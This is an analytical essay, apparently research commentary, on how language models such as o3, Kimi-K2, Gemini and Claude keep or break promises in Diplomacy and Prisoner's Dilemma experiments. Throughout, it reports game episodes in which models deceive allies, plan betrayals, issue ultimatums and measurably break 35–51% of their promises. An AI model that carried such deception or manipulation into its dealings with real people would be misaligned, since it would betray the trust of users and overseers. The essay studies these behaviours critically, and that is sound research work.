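The prompts for writing orders also include the year in which the game will end, which matters for the earlier test of whether an agent retaliates when it has no future to protect. But a model with six centers in the final year cannot reach 18, and its instructions give it no other goal. Attacking an old betrayer therefore can't hurt its chances of winning, so the attack would be weak evidence of a grudge.

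Changes in prompt wording greatly changed how the models played. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive versions of the prompts. Mistral-Small, another small Mistral model, held with 58.9% of its orders before the changes and 24.1% under the last version, which compared units to "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with that version, up from three out of ten. The last version also required the model to name at least one center it would capture. If all the centers within reach belong to allies, a model can comply only by planning a betrayal.

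Larger models respond to such coaching too. According to Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), aggressive prompting turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a formidable contender. Every then offered $1,000 in prizes for the best prompting of an agent to victory, which makes sense only if prompts affect the results considerably.

These comparisons show that the models attack more when told to, but not how many betrayals the prompts caused, because none of them measured broken promises. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the framework "intentionally elicits" betrayal, along with alliances, negotiation and persuasion.

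One of their case studies shows how hard it is to tell whether a model acted on its instructions or its own inclination. Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played France, and Devstral-Small played Italy. In Fall 1906, France demanded that Italy pull its armies back from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France would move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany, and the two could discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. Italy did everything France asked. In Spring 1908, France invaded Italy and planned to send the army in Tuscany on to Rome. Kimi-K2 explained in its diary that the move "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion".

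Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 treats agreements with weaker players as temporary conveniences, which fits what it did. But "further expansion" is also close to the goal set in its system prompt, and a model with no views about promises could have written the same entry. Replaying the turn with a prompt that made survival the only goal, or that allowed a draw, would help show whether the entry reflects the model's view of agreements or just its prompt.

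### The episodes that Every published

Every's June games came before the paper, and their prompts may have differed from the published ones. Every (2025) reports running dozens of games of up to 36 hours each, and describes a few of the most dramatic moments in a newsletter. Every is a media company promoting its own project, and these highlights aren't evidence of how often anything happened. Two dozen games would contain more than 500 pairs of players, and a newsletter would have little reason to mention an alliance that lasted quietly to the end.

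Most of the anecdotes are about o3. In one game, it played Italy and told Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while secretly arranging Germany's downfall. According to Every, o3 kept up different false stories with different players for more than 40 game years.

Another episode began when Gemini 2.5 Pro, again as Germany, looked likely to win. o3 led a coalition to stop it but secretly protected it from elimination, then changed course at the last moment and won the game itself. A calculating player could have good reasons to stop Germany and still keep it alive. Stopping Germany prevented an immediate defeat, but if Germany had collapsed, its centers might have gone to o3's partners and made one of them the new leader. A weak but surviving Germany also kept those partners busy.

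Duffy's article naming the winners is partly paywalled, but press reports give some of its details. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports 15 runs of the game, with o3 the overwhelming winner and Gemini 2.5 Pro winning once. It also reports that o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". Firstpost, an Indian news site, calls o3 "ChatGPT 3.0" throughout, so its finer details deserve some caution.

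If the diary entry is as reported, o3 deceived Germany deliberately, but it may not have been unusual in planning to betray its allies. Duffy's article on building the game includes a screenshot of notes by o3, playing Italy, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing France, and the caption describes each plotting to betray the other. Firstpost also reports that Duffy found Llama 4 Maverick surprisingly good at winning allies and planning betrayals. Perhaps several models planned betrayals and o3 was mainly better at carrying them out.

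The paper's benchmark games further complicate o3's reputation. In them, the tested model always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, and its score combined years survived, supply centers held and a bonus for winning early. With negotiation, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, which could easily be chance. Without negotiation, o3 led by 3.1 points, which is less likely to be chance. Other players also liked o3 more than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships may have made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

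If they are right, the model best known for betrayal also gave up gains to keep some of its agreements. The evidence for this is thin, though. Negotiation might have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hindered o3, since Kimi-K2 won concessions with ultimatums like the one to Italy. The team also reports no test of whether negotiation changed the gap between the two models, only tests of whether each gap differed from zero.

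DeepSeek's R1 became known for opening one game with the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." In Every's launch article, Duffy wrote that R1 chose this aggression unprompted. Nobody had asked R1 for a threat, but if its prompt resembled the published one, R1 had been instructed to expand aggressively.

The message also isn't a threat in Schelling's sense, because it gives the other player no way to avoid the attack. It came at the start of a game, so R1 had no betrayal to avenge. If R1 meant to attack, the message only gave its victim time to prepare, and CICERO's filter for strategic value would probably have rejected it. Every adds that R1 changed personality depending on which country it played. That suggests role-play more than a stable personality, and playing against R1 as Turkey would have taught others little about how it would behave as France in the next game.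 Despite this style, R1 came close to winning more than once, according to Firstpost.

### Why did Claude keep the peace?

Anthropic's Claude models come closest to showing loyalty that hurt their own chances of winning. Every writes that the models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, and that they couldn't stop cooperating when survival required deception. Lacort and Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, describe Claude Opus 4 as a self-destructive pacifist that refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat. They attribute this refusal to Anthropic's safety principles, and warn that people see loyalty where there are only constraints from training.

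If Anthropic's training leads Claude to keep a promise that it would gain by breaking, the training is a commitment device, like the punishment that DeepMind built into its agents, so training and commitment aren't really rival explanations. A more useful question is whether Claude's restraint depends on having made a promise or an alliance. A loyal player spares its ally but will attack anyone else, whereas a model trained to avoid harm might hesitate to attack or deceive any player, ally or not.

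The most detailed account of Claude's play, from Firstpost, suggests that Claude wasn't always loyal. Claude started one game as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3 persuaded it to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won. Firstpost doesn't report whether Claude attacked Gemini or merely stopped helping it, but Claude seems to have been attracted by an outcome that several players could share. Every's published rules don't mention draws, so o3 may have been offering something the game didn't allow.

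Claude Opus 4's ratings also suggest a general preference for good relations. Unlike the other models, it did not start rating everyone lower as it gained centers. A player loyal to one ally would not have needed to think well of all the others. However, the ratings don't show how Opus 4 acted, and it could have attacked neighbors it called friends.

A little evidence comes from outside Diplomacy. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports on a repeated game in which each model chose whether to collaborate with a partner. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving after a betrayal, followed by OpenAI's. This makes a broad cooperative tendency more plausible, although forgiving a partner can also benefit the forgiver when the game continues.

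Weak play could produce much of the same behavior. Many models in the paper's games, especially small ones, used more than half of their orders to hold, and a player who rarely attacks will keep most promises of peace without trying. GPT-5 looked harmless until Every changed its prompt. A Claude model that missed a winning attack on its ally would look as loyal as one that saw the attack and declined it.

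In later tests, Every found Claude Sonnet 4 to be a strong, fast player without any special prompting, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 are different models, and Every's remark doesn't show whether Sonnet 4 did well by attacking its allies. Better evidence would be a turn in which Claude wrote that attacking a partner would be profitable and that sparing it would probably lose the game, then spared it anyway. The harness prompts models to reason before they write their orders, so the game records may contain such passages, but neither Firstpost nor Lacort and Alfaro quote one.

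On this evidence, Claude seems more likely to have been reluctant to attack or deceive anyone than loyal to particular allies, and weak play may explain some of the rest of its behavior. Claude also didn't get much of the benefit that trustworthy players should get under Frank's theory. In the one alliance that Firstpost describes in any detail, o3 sought Claude out and then eliminated it. Players can safely trust an ally that they know will keep the peace whatever happens, but they can also betray it without fear of retaliation.

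### Results for newer models

Newer models have since superseded all those in Every's original games. The most recent public Diplomacy scores seem to be on CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results. Its *Diplomacy Arena* page lists 15 models, none released in 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% |
| o3 | 58% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% |
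| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5 (minimal setting) | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% |

CodeSOTA calls the score "performance" without defining it further, and doesn't describe the prompts or the opponents. Still, two later Claude models scored close to o3, so whatever held back the Claude models in June 2025 doesn't seem to have held these two back much. Anthropic may have changed the training, the newer models may read the board better, or the prompts may have pushed them harder. The scores don't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the newer models betrayed anyone.

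*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models in the game focus on final results and leave the negotiations relatively unexplored.

The nearest comparison for a more recent model comes from a different game, *Agent Island*, in which language models compete through cooperation, conflict and persuasion until one of them wins. Over 999 games among 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first with an estimated skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. The ranking is based on who wins, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 kept its agreements or broke them.

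## How often do language models break their promises?

Duffy and colleagues estimated that four models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises, depending on the model. Those rates probably include promises that a model tried but failed to keep, and some messages that were only suggestions.

### How the team counted

The four models were Gemini-2.5-Flash, Kimi-K2, Mistral-Small and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each played France in eight games, and two instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as judges. The first read France's messages, picked out the promises and sorted them into four kinds:

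- neutrality, or staying out of a conflict
- defense, meaning a non-aggression pact or an offer of protection
- offense, meaning a joint attack
- support for another player's units

When the judge found several possible promises, the team used the one the judge was most confident about. The second judge compared that promise with the orders France gave at the end of the same turn. Attacking a player after promising them peace counted as a betrayal, as did helping someone else attack them or failing to give promised support.

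| Share of promises broken | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defense | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Offense | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

The models also made different kinds of promises. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's were about joint attacks, which often fail, while Gemini most often promised neutrality.

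| Share of promises made | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 41.8% | 48.8% | 31.9% | 30.4% |
| Defense | 14.7% | 7.9% | 27.8% | 13.3% |
| Offense | 25.2% | 25.6% | 5.4% | 47.9% |
| Support | 18.3% | 17.7% | 35.0% | 8.4% |

### Is Kimi-K2 less reliable, or does it make riskier promises?

Multiplying each of Kimi-K2's rates by the share of its promises of that kind reproduces its overall figure:

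0.304 × 29.9 + 0.133 × 49.3 + 0.479 × 61.6 + 0.084 × 71.8 ≈ 51.2%

Now suppose that Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises but broken each kind as often as it actually did:

0.418 × 29.9 + 0.147 × 49.3 + 0.252 × 61.6 + 0.183 × 71.8 ≈ 48.4%

The same calculation for Gemini, using its own rates and mix of promises, gives 34.2%. (The reported figure is 35.2%, perhaps because the team averaged the rates of the eight games.) The gap between the two models is about 17 points. Giving Kimi-K2 the safer mix closes only 3 of those points, while giving Gemini the riskier mix raises its rate to 39.8% and closes nearly 6. Either way, at least two thirds of the gap comes from how often the models broke each kind of promise.

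With Gemini's mix of promises, neutrality and defense account for 12.6 of the remaining 14.2 points. The two models broke promises of joint attack at nearly the same rate, and their rates for promises of support differed by only six points.

### Why promises to act fail so often

In the earlier example of the French army in Burgundy, only one order keeps a promise to support an English attack from Belgium on Ruhr, while almost any order keeps a promise to stay out of Belgium. Leaving supports aside, the army can hold or move to any of seven provinces, so a player who chose among these eight orders at random would enter Belgium 12.5% of the time. Gemini broke 10.4% of its neutrality promises. The comparison is crude, because France has several units and many of the players it makes promises to are out of reach, but it shows that a model could keep most of its neutrality promises without trying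 to.

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern shows that the models are starting to understand what they give up strategically by keeping a promise. In their view, the models make promises they can easily keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. This is plausible for promises of support, because a supporting unit uses its turn to help another player. It explains promises of joint attacks less well, since the models broke about 60% to 78% of them. France usually gains from attacking a third country with help, and the prompts told it to expand, so a calculating player should keep many of those promises out of self-interest.

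Part of the explanation is probably what the first judge counted as a promise. Its instructions include suggestions that begin "Let's" or "We should", and conditional offers such as "If you..., then I...". Suppose France writes to Italy, "Let's attack Munich together," Italy refuses, and France sensibly calls off the attack. The second judge could easily record a betrayal, because its instructions tell it to consider the sender's later actions and the pressure the sender was under, but not whether the other player agreed or met the condition. It could also record a betrayal when France promises an attack for next year, because it checks only the current turn's orders.

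Models fail to keep support promises partly because they are bad at writing support orders, especially for another player's units, which they have to work out without help from the harness. According to the paper's appendix, models rarely used supports, and the ones they wrote were often invalid. Giving Devstral-Small an explanation and twelve worked examples improved its orders overall but barely improved its supports.

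The game engine rejected only 6–14% of all orders, far too few to explain the 60–78% of promises broken, but that average includes easy moves and holds. Only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded. Kimi-K2 kept 28% of its support promises, so if the judge counted every unsuccessful support as a broken promise, it would have attempted about 56% of them and never attempted the other 44%. This assumption is generous to the models, since some supports failed only because an enemy attacked the supporting unit. However, Kimi-K2 may have tried and failed to work out how to write some of the orders it never attempted.

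### Which broken promises must be choices?

The harness turns unusable orders into holds, so a technical failure can break a promise to help, but a model can attack a neighbor only by writing a valid order. Neutrality promises are therefore the best of the four kinds for judging whether a model chose to break its word. Kimi-K2 broke nearly three times as large a share of them as Gemini did. Defense promises are nearly as useful, but they include offers of protection, which a technical failure can break.

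Neutrality and defense together account for about 30% of Kimi-K2's broken promises and 20% of Gemini's. Most of the betrayals counted are therefore of other kinds, which a failure, a refused proposal or an unmet condition could explain, so I wouldn't say that Kimi-K2 chose to betray its partners half the time.

Even an attack after a promise of neutrality might not be a deliberate breach, because the model may have left the promise out of the notes it writes for itself before choosing orders. In those notes, the model is prompted to state which agreed moves it intends to carry out. Comparing the notes with the orders could therefore show whether a model that failed to give a promised support had decided not to give it or had written the order incorrectly. The team does not report this comparison. The second judge also had to label each betrayal as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or made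 under pressure, but the paper doesn't publish those labels, and none of them covers a failed attempt to keep a promise.

The measure can also be too lenient. A promise of peace counts as kept if France honors it for one turn, even if France attacks on the next. Kimi-K2's bargain with Italy in Fall 1906, which it broke in Spring 1908, would probably have counted as kept. Most promises of peace are also never tested. The team found higher betrayal rates against immediate neighbors, as expected, because those are the players France can attack.

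### How far to trust the judges

To check the judging, the team compared three GPT-4o judges on 50 messages. They agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges agreed on 84% of the messages, and a kappa of 0.5 implies that they would have agreed on 68% by chance. Two judges would agree that often if each gave one answer to 80% of the messages and the other answer to the rest, regardless of what the messages said. The real judges did only moderately better than that.

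The judges were also copies of one model, differing only in temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Such copies can all make the same mistake, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges. The check used messages, so it probably tested whether the judges could recognize promises, not whether they could tell if the orders matched those promises.

Errors in that second step would affect low rates most. If the judge got a random 10% of its verdicts wrong, a model that kept all its neutrality promises would appear to have broken 10% of them. Gemini's true rate could therefore be close to zero. Random errors can't explain why Kimi-K2's rate is so much higher, because they pull every rate toward 50%, which shrinks the measured differences between models.

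The team also doesn't report the number of promises. If it used one promise a turn, eight games lasting until 1925 would give at most 400 for each model, and about 22 of Mistral-Small's would be promises of joint attack. Its 78.1% figure for those promises could then be off by about 15 percentage points by chance.

The paper's later version, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, keeps all these figures, including both tables and the kappa. It does correct the sign of one correlation. Models that wrote more aggressively had worse relationships, with coefficients from −0.75 to −0.93, but the first version gave one end of that range as 0.75. The later version also drops the appendix with the judges' instructions, so its readers can't see that even a suggestion may count as a promise.

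These figures don't support a comparison with people. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had human Diplomacy players label every message they sent. The players marked close to 5% as lies, even with a $10 bonus for whoever told the most successful ones. But most messages promise nothing, and a player who sincerely promises support and later changes their mind hasn't lied. Wongkamjan and colleagues use a stricter count that compares a stated order with the submitted one. This is closer to the language-model study, but it is also a rate per message.

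### Games where keeping a promise takes no skill

Simpler games remove most of the doubt about whether the models can play competently. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play six such games in groups of five, over ten rounds. Each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced its move to the group, saw the others' announcements and then made its move, which didn't have to match what it had announced.

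In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Any of these models can write either order equally easily. Each diner gains 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish gains the most.

When playing with copies of itself, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time in this game but 15.3% of the time in another, where the group's reward depends on its least hardworking member. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the six games, and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%. How often a model breaks its promises therefore depends on the game, and the Diplomacy rates may depend as much on playing France against weak opponents as on the models.

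In the settings where models broke their announcements most often, they had privately planned more than 90% of the breaks. Those breaks seem deliberate, though the plan is only text the model wrote when asked to state its intended move and its announcement separately. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in that game, and mostly seems to have changed its move after hearing from the other players.

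A deliberate break isn't always a betrayal. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, about as many as GPT-5.2, but it announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones. Copies of Llama earned almost the full 3 points each, while copies of GPT-5.2 ordered expensive dishes and earned 2.

An earlier experiment by much of the same team suggests that models may also break promises without considering them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had publicly announced, then let them choose a move in a single round. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind more than 20,000 of these departures, and for most models the majority showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The models had not made these promises themselves, which may be why they ignored them. Still,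 much of what happens in Diplomacy could come from models looking for their best move, without incompetence or plotting, when they are told in the prompt for orders that only reaching 18 centers counts.

When the models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so 72.9% of the time if it wouldn't hurt the group and 38.4% of the time if it would. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the difference may not be due to consideration for others.

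Agents also seem to usually keep promises of peace outside Diplomacy. In the resource-sharing game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents misstated their next move in 44% of declarations when they had no permission to lie, and in 65% when they did. Only about 0.4–2% of all declarations were backstabs, in which an agent declared peace and then broke it. This resembles the low rate at which agents break promises of neutrality in Diplomacy, but the percentages aren't comparable because the 0.4–2% is a share of all declarations, including those that weren't peaceful.

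### Did promises hold o3 back?

Some evidence that agreements restrain a model comes from o3, which was not in the promise count. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory, and tested this by running the same benchmark without negotiation.

| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With negotiation | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
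| Without negotiation | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. One point equals one supply center or a win one year earlier. With negotiation, o3 averaged 41.2 points and Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6, each with a margin of error above 3 points.

If the team is right, o3 gave up about two supply centers per game to keep its agreements, which would be the clearest sign in any of these experiments of a model staying loyal even when it hurt its own position.

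But one significant lead and one insignificant lead don't show that the lead changed. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.3 and 2.4 points. The lead grew by 2.45 points, with a standard error of √(1.3² + 2.4²), or about 2.7. A change this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

Even if the change is real, it may have happened because Kimi-K2 could no longer issue ultimatums. Removing negotiation should raise o3's score if obligations had restrained it, and lower Kimi-K2's if threats had helped it. The paper reports only the gap between the two scores, so readers can't tell which one changed.

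o3 may also have been waiting. Its longest deception in Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* lasted more than 40 game years, while the benchmark stopped in 1925, after 25. A patient betrayer would have spent much of that time being liked and leaving its allies' centers alone, and its score would have suffered in the same way as a loyal player's. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find the turns when o3 could have taken an ally's center and didn't, then let those games run on.

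## What do the models do after they have been betrayed?

Duffy and colleagues counted how often models broke their promises, but they did not track which victims retaliated, how hard or for how long. Their Diplomacy games offer some indirect evidence in the ratings models gave one another and in two games that Kimi-K2 played very differently.

### Hostility that grows with strength

As noted earlier, models that gained supply centers gave lower ratings than they received. If betrayal were the main source of hostility, they should have given higher ratings than they received. A player gains centers mostly by taking them from others, so the strongest player has usually done more harm than it has suffered.

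Suppose France has 12 centers, including three it took from England. A model that bore grudges would rate France as an enemy when playing England, but would have little reason to rate England as one when playing France. The gap in the actual ratings fits the earlier suggestion that a strong player uses the "enemy" label for its next target.

The averages can't answer this question because they combine players who were treated very differently. If England rates France at −2 and the other five players rate it at 0, France's average rating is about −0.3, which looks almost neutral even though the one player it betrayed gave it the lowest possible rating. Eliminated players also stop giving ratings, and the players France treated worst are the most likely to have been eliminated. A leading player often faces a coalition that includes former allies, so some of its low ratings could be a response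 to real betrayals.

A better test would follow individual pairs of players. Researchers could find the turns on which a player attacked England after promising it peace, then compare England's later ratings of that player with its ratings of an equally strong neighbor who attacked without promising anything. If England resents broken promises, it should rate the betrayer lower, and a grudge would keep that rating low for game years after the attacks stopped. The harness collects the messages, orders and ratings needed for this comparison, but Duffy and colleagues do not report one.

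Claude Opus 4 is the exception to the pattern, but its ratings also don't show how it treated a player who had betrayed it.

### Kimi-K2 as conqueror and as victim

In the game described earlier, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy, played by Devstral-Small, withdraw two armies. It threatened that Munich, Venice and Trieste would be French by 1907 if Italy refused, and offered a choice between "peace with a secure Italian boot" and "a French boot on your throat". Italy complied, but France invaded a year and a half later.

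The bargain helped the invasion, because the army that France had moved to Tuscany as an apparent concession was now next to Rome, and a fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea could support it. Italy had kept its side of the agreement, so France had nothing to avenge and turned hostile when it had the opportunity. Duffy and colleagues don't describe how Italy responded.

In another game, Kimi-K2 was the victim. It played Turkey, and o3 played Russia. In Fall 1903, Russia was about to retake Sevastopol, but Turkey still had a defensible position in Constantinople and Ankara. o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed. On the next turn, Russia took Constantinople and moved to capture Ankara. Kimi-K2 kept asking for cooperation as its position collapsed.

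By Fall 1905, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, was losing its last center. o3, signing as the Tsar, asked it to disband its remaining fleet, in Syria, and in return promised an honorable exit and no trouble "in any future games". The published prompts include nothing from earlier games, so a later o3 would not have known about this promise. Kimi-K2 accepted and asked o3 to keep its word. It then told its conqueror that Italy had asked for help with Greece, which Kimi-K2 took as a sign that Italy was desperate to secure Albania before Austria could.

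Russia kept attacking after selling Turkey a ceasefire, which is a betrayal by most standards, but Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, didn't retaliate. It is hard to see this as good strategy. A calculating player would probably have defended Ankara from the start or, once pleading had failed, offered its remaining units to Russia's rivals. Kimi-K2 may have yielded out of a trained habit of agreeableness, or misjudged how defensible its position was.

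Kimi-K2's last message as Turkey accuses Italy of betraying a Mediterranean partnership, passes on intelligence that could hurt Italy, and warns Russia that "the monster you have unleashed will turn on its creators". Duffy and colleagues describe the message as a gracious acceptance of defeat, but it is less gracious than that, and Kimi-K2 may have been settling a score with Italy. Even if it was, the message would be weak evidence of a grudge, because Turkey was about to be eliminated and Kimi-K2 had nothing to lose by sending it.

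The two games show that the same model can exploit a partner in one setting and submit in another. Duffy and colleagues attribute the difference to the opponent's strength, and suggest that Kimi-K2 somehow assesses who it is facing. However, the published prompts name the countries but not the models playing them, so Kimi-K2 would have had to infer o3's skill from its messages and moves. The positions also differed, since France was dominant and making demands while Turkey was under attack and receiving them. Perhaps Kimi-K2 presses when it is strong on the board and yields when it is weak, whoever the opponent is.

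The team's method of replaying single turns could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could return to Fall 1903, put Devstral-Small in charge of Russia, have it send the same demand, and see whether Kimi-K2 still gave up Constantinople. The team chose the two games to illustrate a contrast, and the games don't show how often Kimi-K2 behaves in either way.

### Cooperation after being exploited

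In simpler games, researchers can count responses to betrayal directly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the study behind the 404 Media report mentioned earlier, used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The game has a fixed probability of ending after each round, and the models are told this probability. No game lasts longer than 30 rounds.

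Most of their seven tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of two language models and ten simple programs. One program, Tit for Tat, copies its opponent's last move. Another, Grim Trigger, never cooperates again once its opponent has defected, like a DeepMind agent that refuses all further contracts with a player that has broken one. Every player played every other player in each of five phases, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The prompt gave each language model the goal of maximizing its total score and the history of moves against its current opponent. The model explained each move before making it.

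The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. "Exploited" means the model cooperated in the previous round while its opponent defected, and "exploiting" means the reverse.

| Model | Chance of ending each round | Cooperation overall | After being exploited | After exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 85.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| | 25% | 76.8% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
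| | 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 87.6% | 15.5% | 33.3% |
| | 25% | 87.1% | 18.5% | 55.9% |
| | 75% | 95.7% | 16.7% (about six cases) | No cases |

Both models nearly always defected after being exploited, but this is little evidence of anger. Defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the opponent does, so a model gives up nothing in that round by retaliating. A model that forgives by cooperating earns less in that round, and gets nothing if the opponent defects again.

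Another tournament put these two models against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, with a 10% chance of ending after each round. Claude cooperated 62.6% of the time after being exploited, GPT-4o-mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. Despite forgiving most often, Claude went from four copies to five, while GPT-4o-mini fell to three and Gemini rose to six.

GPT-4o-mini was about three times as forgiving here as in the earlier tournament with the same chance of ending, probably because of its opponents. Most were language models that usually cooperated, so a single defection was less likely to be followed by more. The earlier field included programs that defect at random or on alternate moves, and trusting those is a mistake. The percentages combine all opponents, and early and late defections in a game, so they don't measure a fixed willingness to forgive.

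They aren't a good measure of persistence either. If an opponent keeps defecting, a calculating player should keep defecting too. A grudge would show up as continued punishment after the opponent has gone back to cooperating. Those rounds fall in the table's last column, where Gemini went back to cooperating only 20.2% of the time at the lowest chance of ending. But the column also includes rounds in which the model attacked a cooperative opponent without provocation and then did it again, so it can't distinguish a grudge from exploitation. Payne and Alloui-Cros would have to split those rounds by who defected first to separate the two.

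### Does it matter when the game will end?

A player who cooperates only because cooperation will pay off later should stop when there is little future left. Suppose that the opponent is Grim Trigger, and that the game continues after each round with probability δ. Ignoring the limit of 30 rounds, a player who always cooperates expects 3 / (1 − δ) points. A player who defects from the start expects 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

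3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With a 25% chance of ending, cooperation is worth 12 points and defection 8. With a 75% chance, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3.

Gemini's behavior matched this calculation. It cooperated most of the time when the game was likely to continue, and almost never when it was likely to stop. It grew from 2 copies to 16 in the tournament with the 75% chance. The difference in cooperation is good evidence that Gemini cooperated because of expected gains, since anything like loyalty to a partner should not disappear because the game is shorter.

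In the tournament where Gemini has 0% in the "after being exploited" column, it also never cooperated after a round in which both players had cooperated, so the 0% is not a sign of harsher revenge. The drop from 3.4% to 1.7% between the two longer games is too small to interpret because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

GPT-4o-mini lacked this sensitivity. It cooperated more in the shortest games than in the longest, and other players exploited it until no copies remained after the second phase. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, cooperated 80.9% of the time in games with a 10% chance of ending and 80.2% in games with a 25% chance, while Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 63.1% to 47.3%. Claude played only in games with a 10% chance of ending, so its forgiveness could be either a fixed disposition or a sensible response to games that were likely to be long.

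The models' explanations fit their moves. When the game had a 75% chance of ending after any round, GPT-4o-mini acknowledged the figure and then wrote that cooperating "could foster trust". In the sample of explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros examined, Gemini only once mentioned the time horizon and still cooperated under those conditions. It had miscalculated the expected length of the game as four rounds, when the correct answer is about 1.3. Cooperation can be sensible in a game that lasts four rounds on average, so even in this exception Gemini seems to have based its move on a calculation, though a mistaken one.

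A model can be insensitive to the horizon without being emotional. GPT-4o-mini may have learned that cooperation is the right answer in this game and applied it without working out whether cooperating still benefited it. Cooperating even when that left it worse off is a kind of commitment, but it didn't protect GPT-4o-mini. The theory of commitment requires an agent to punish others even when doing so leaves it worse off, and GPT-4o-mini mostly cooperated instead.

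Other experiments give mixed results on the effect of a known endpoint. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a repeated security dilemma, a game in which states might attack out of fear of being attacked. Cooperation broke down in every model when the game had a known end, as game theory predicts for rational players. Adding more players increased conflict, and letting them communicate reduced it. Diplomacy combines all three conditions, since its seven players talk to each other and the prompt in Duffy and colleagues' harness includes the final year.

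Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models behaved differently in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher. They played a public goods game, in which four players each choose how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they didn't cut their contributions in the last round, when contributing could no longer encourage anyone. Teo concludes that they recognize the type of game and recall a suitable level of cooperation, without working backward from the end. If so, a model can respond to whether a game has a fixed end without calculating, and a test for calculation should look at the final round as well as the average contribution.

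### Paying to punish

A test for anything like anger needs a punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied how much the punisher lost. An observer with 10 points saw one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or unfairly, at worst 20 to 10. The observer could then give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each observer made 60 decisions, one for every combination of six splits and ten amounts. Each decision involved a new pair of players, so an observer had nothing to gain later by punishing anyone.

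Before and after each decision, the observer rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. The team compared 1,017 people with as many simulated participants from each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

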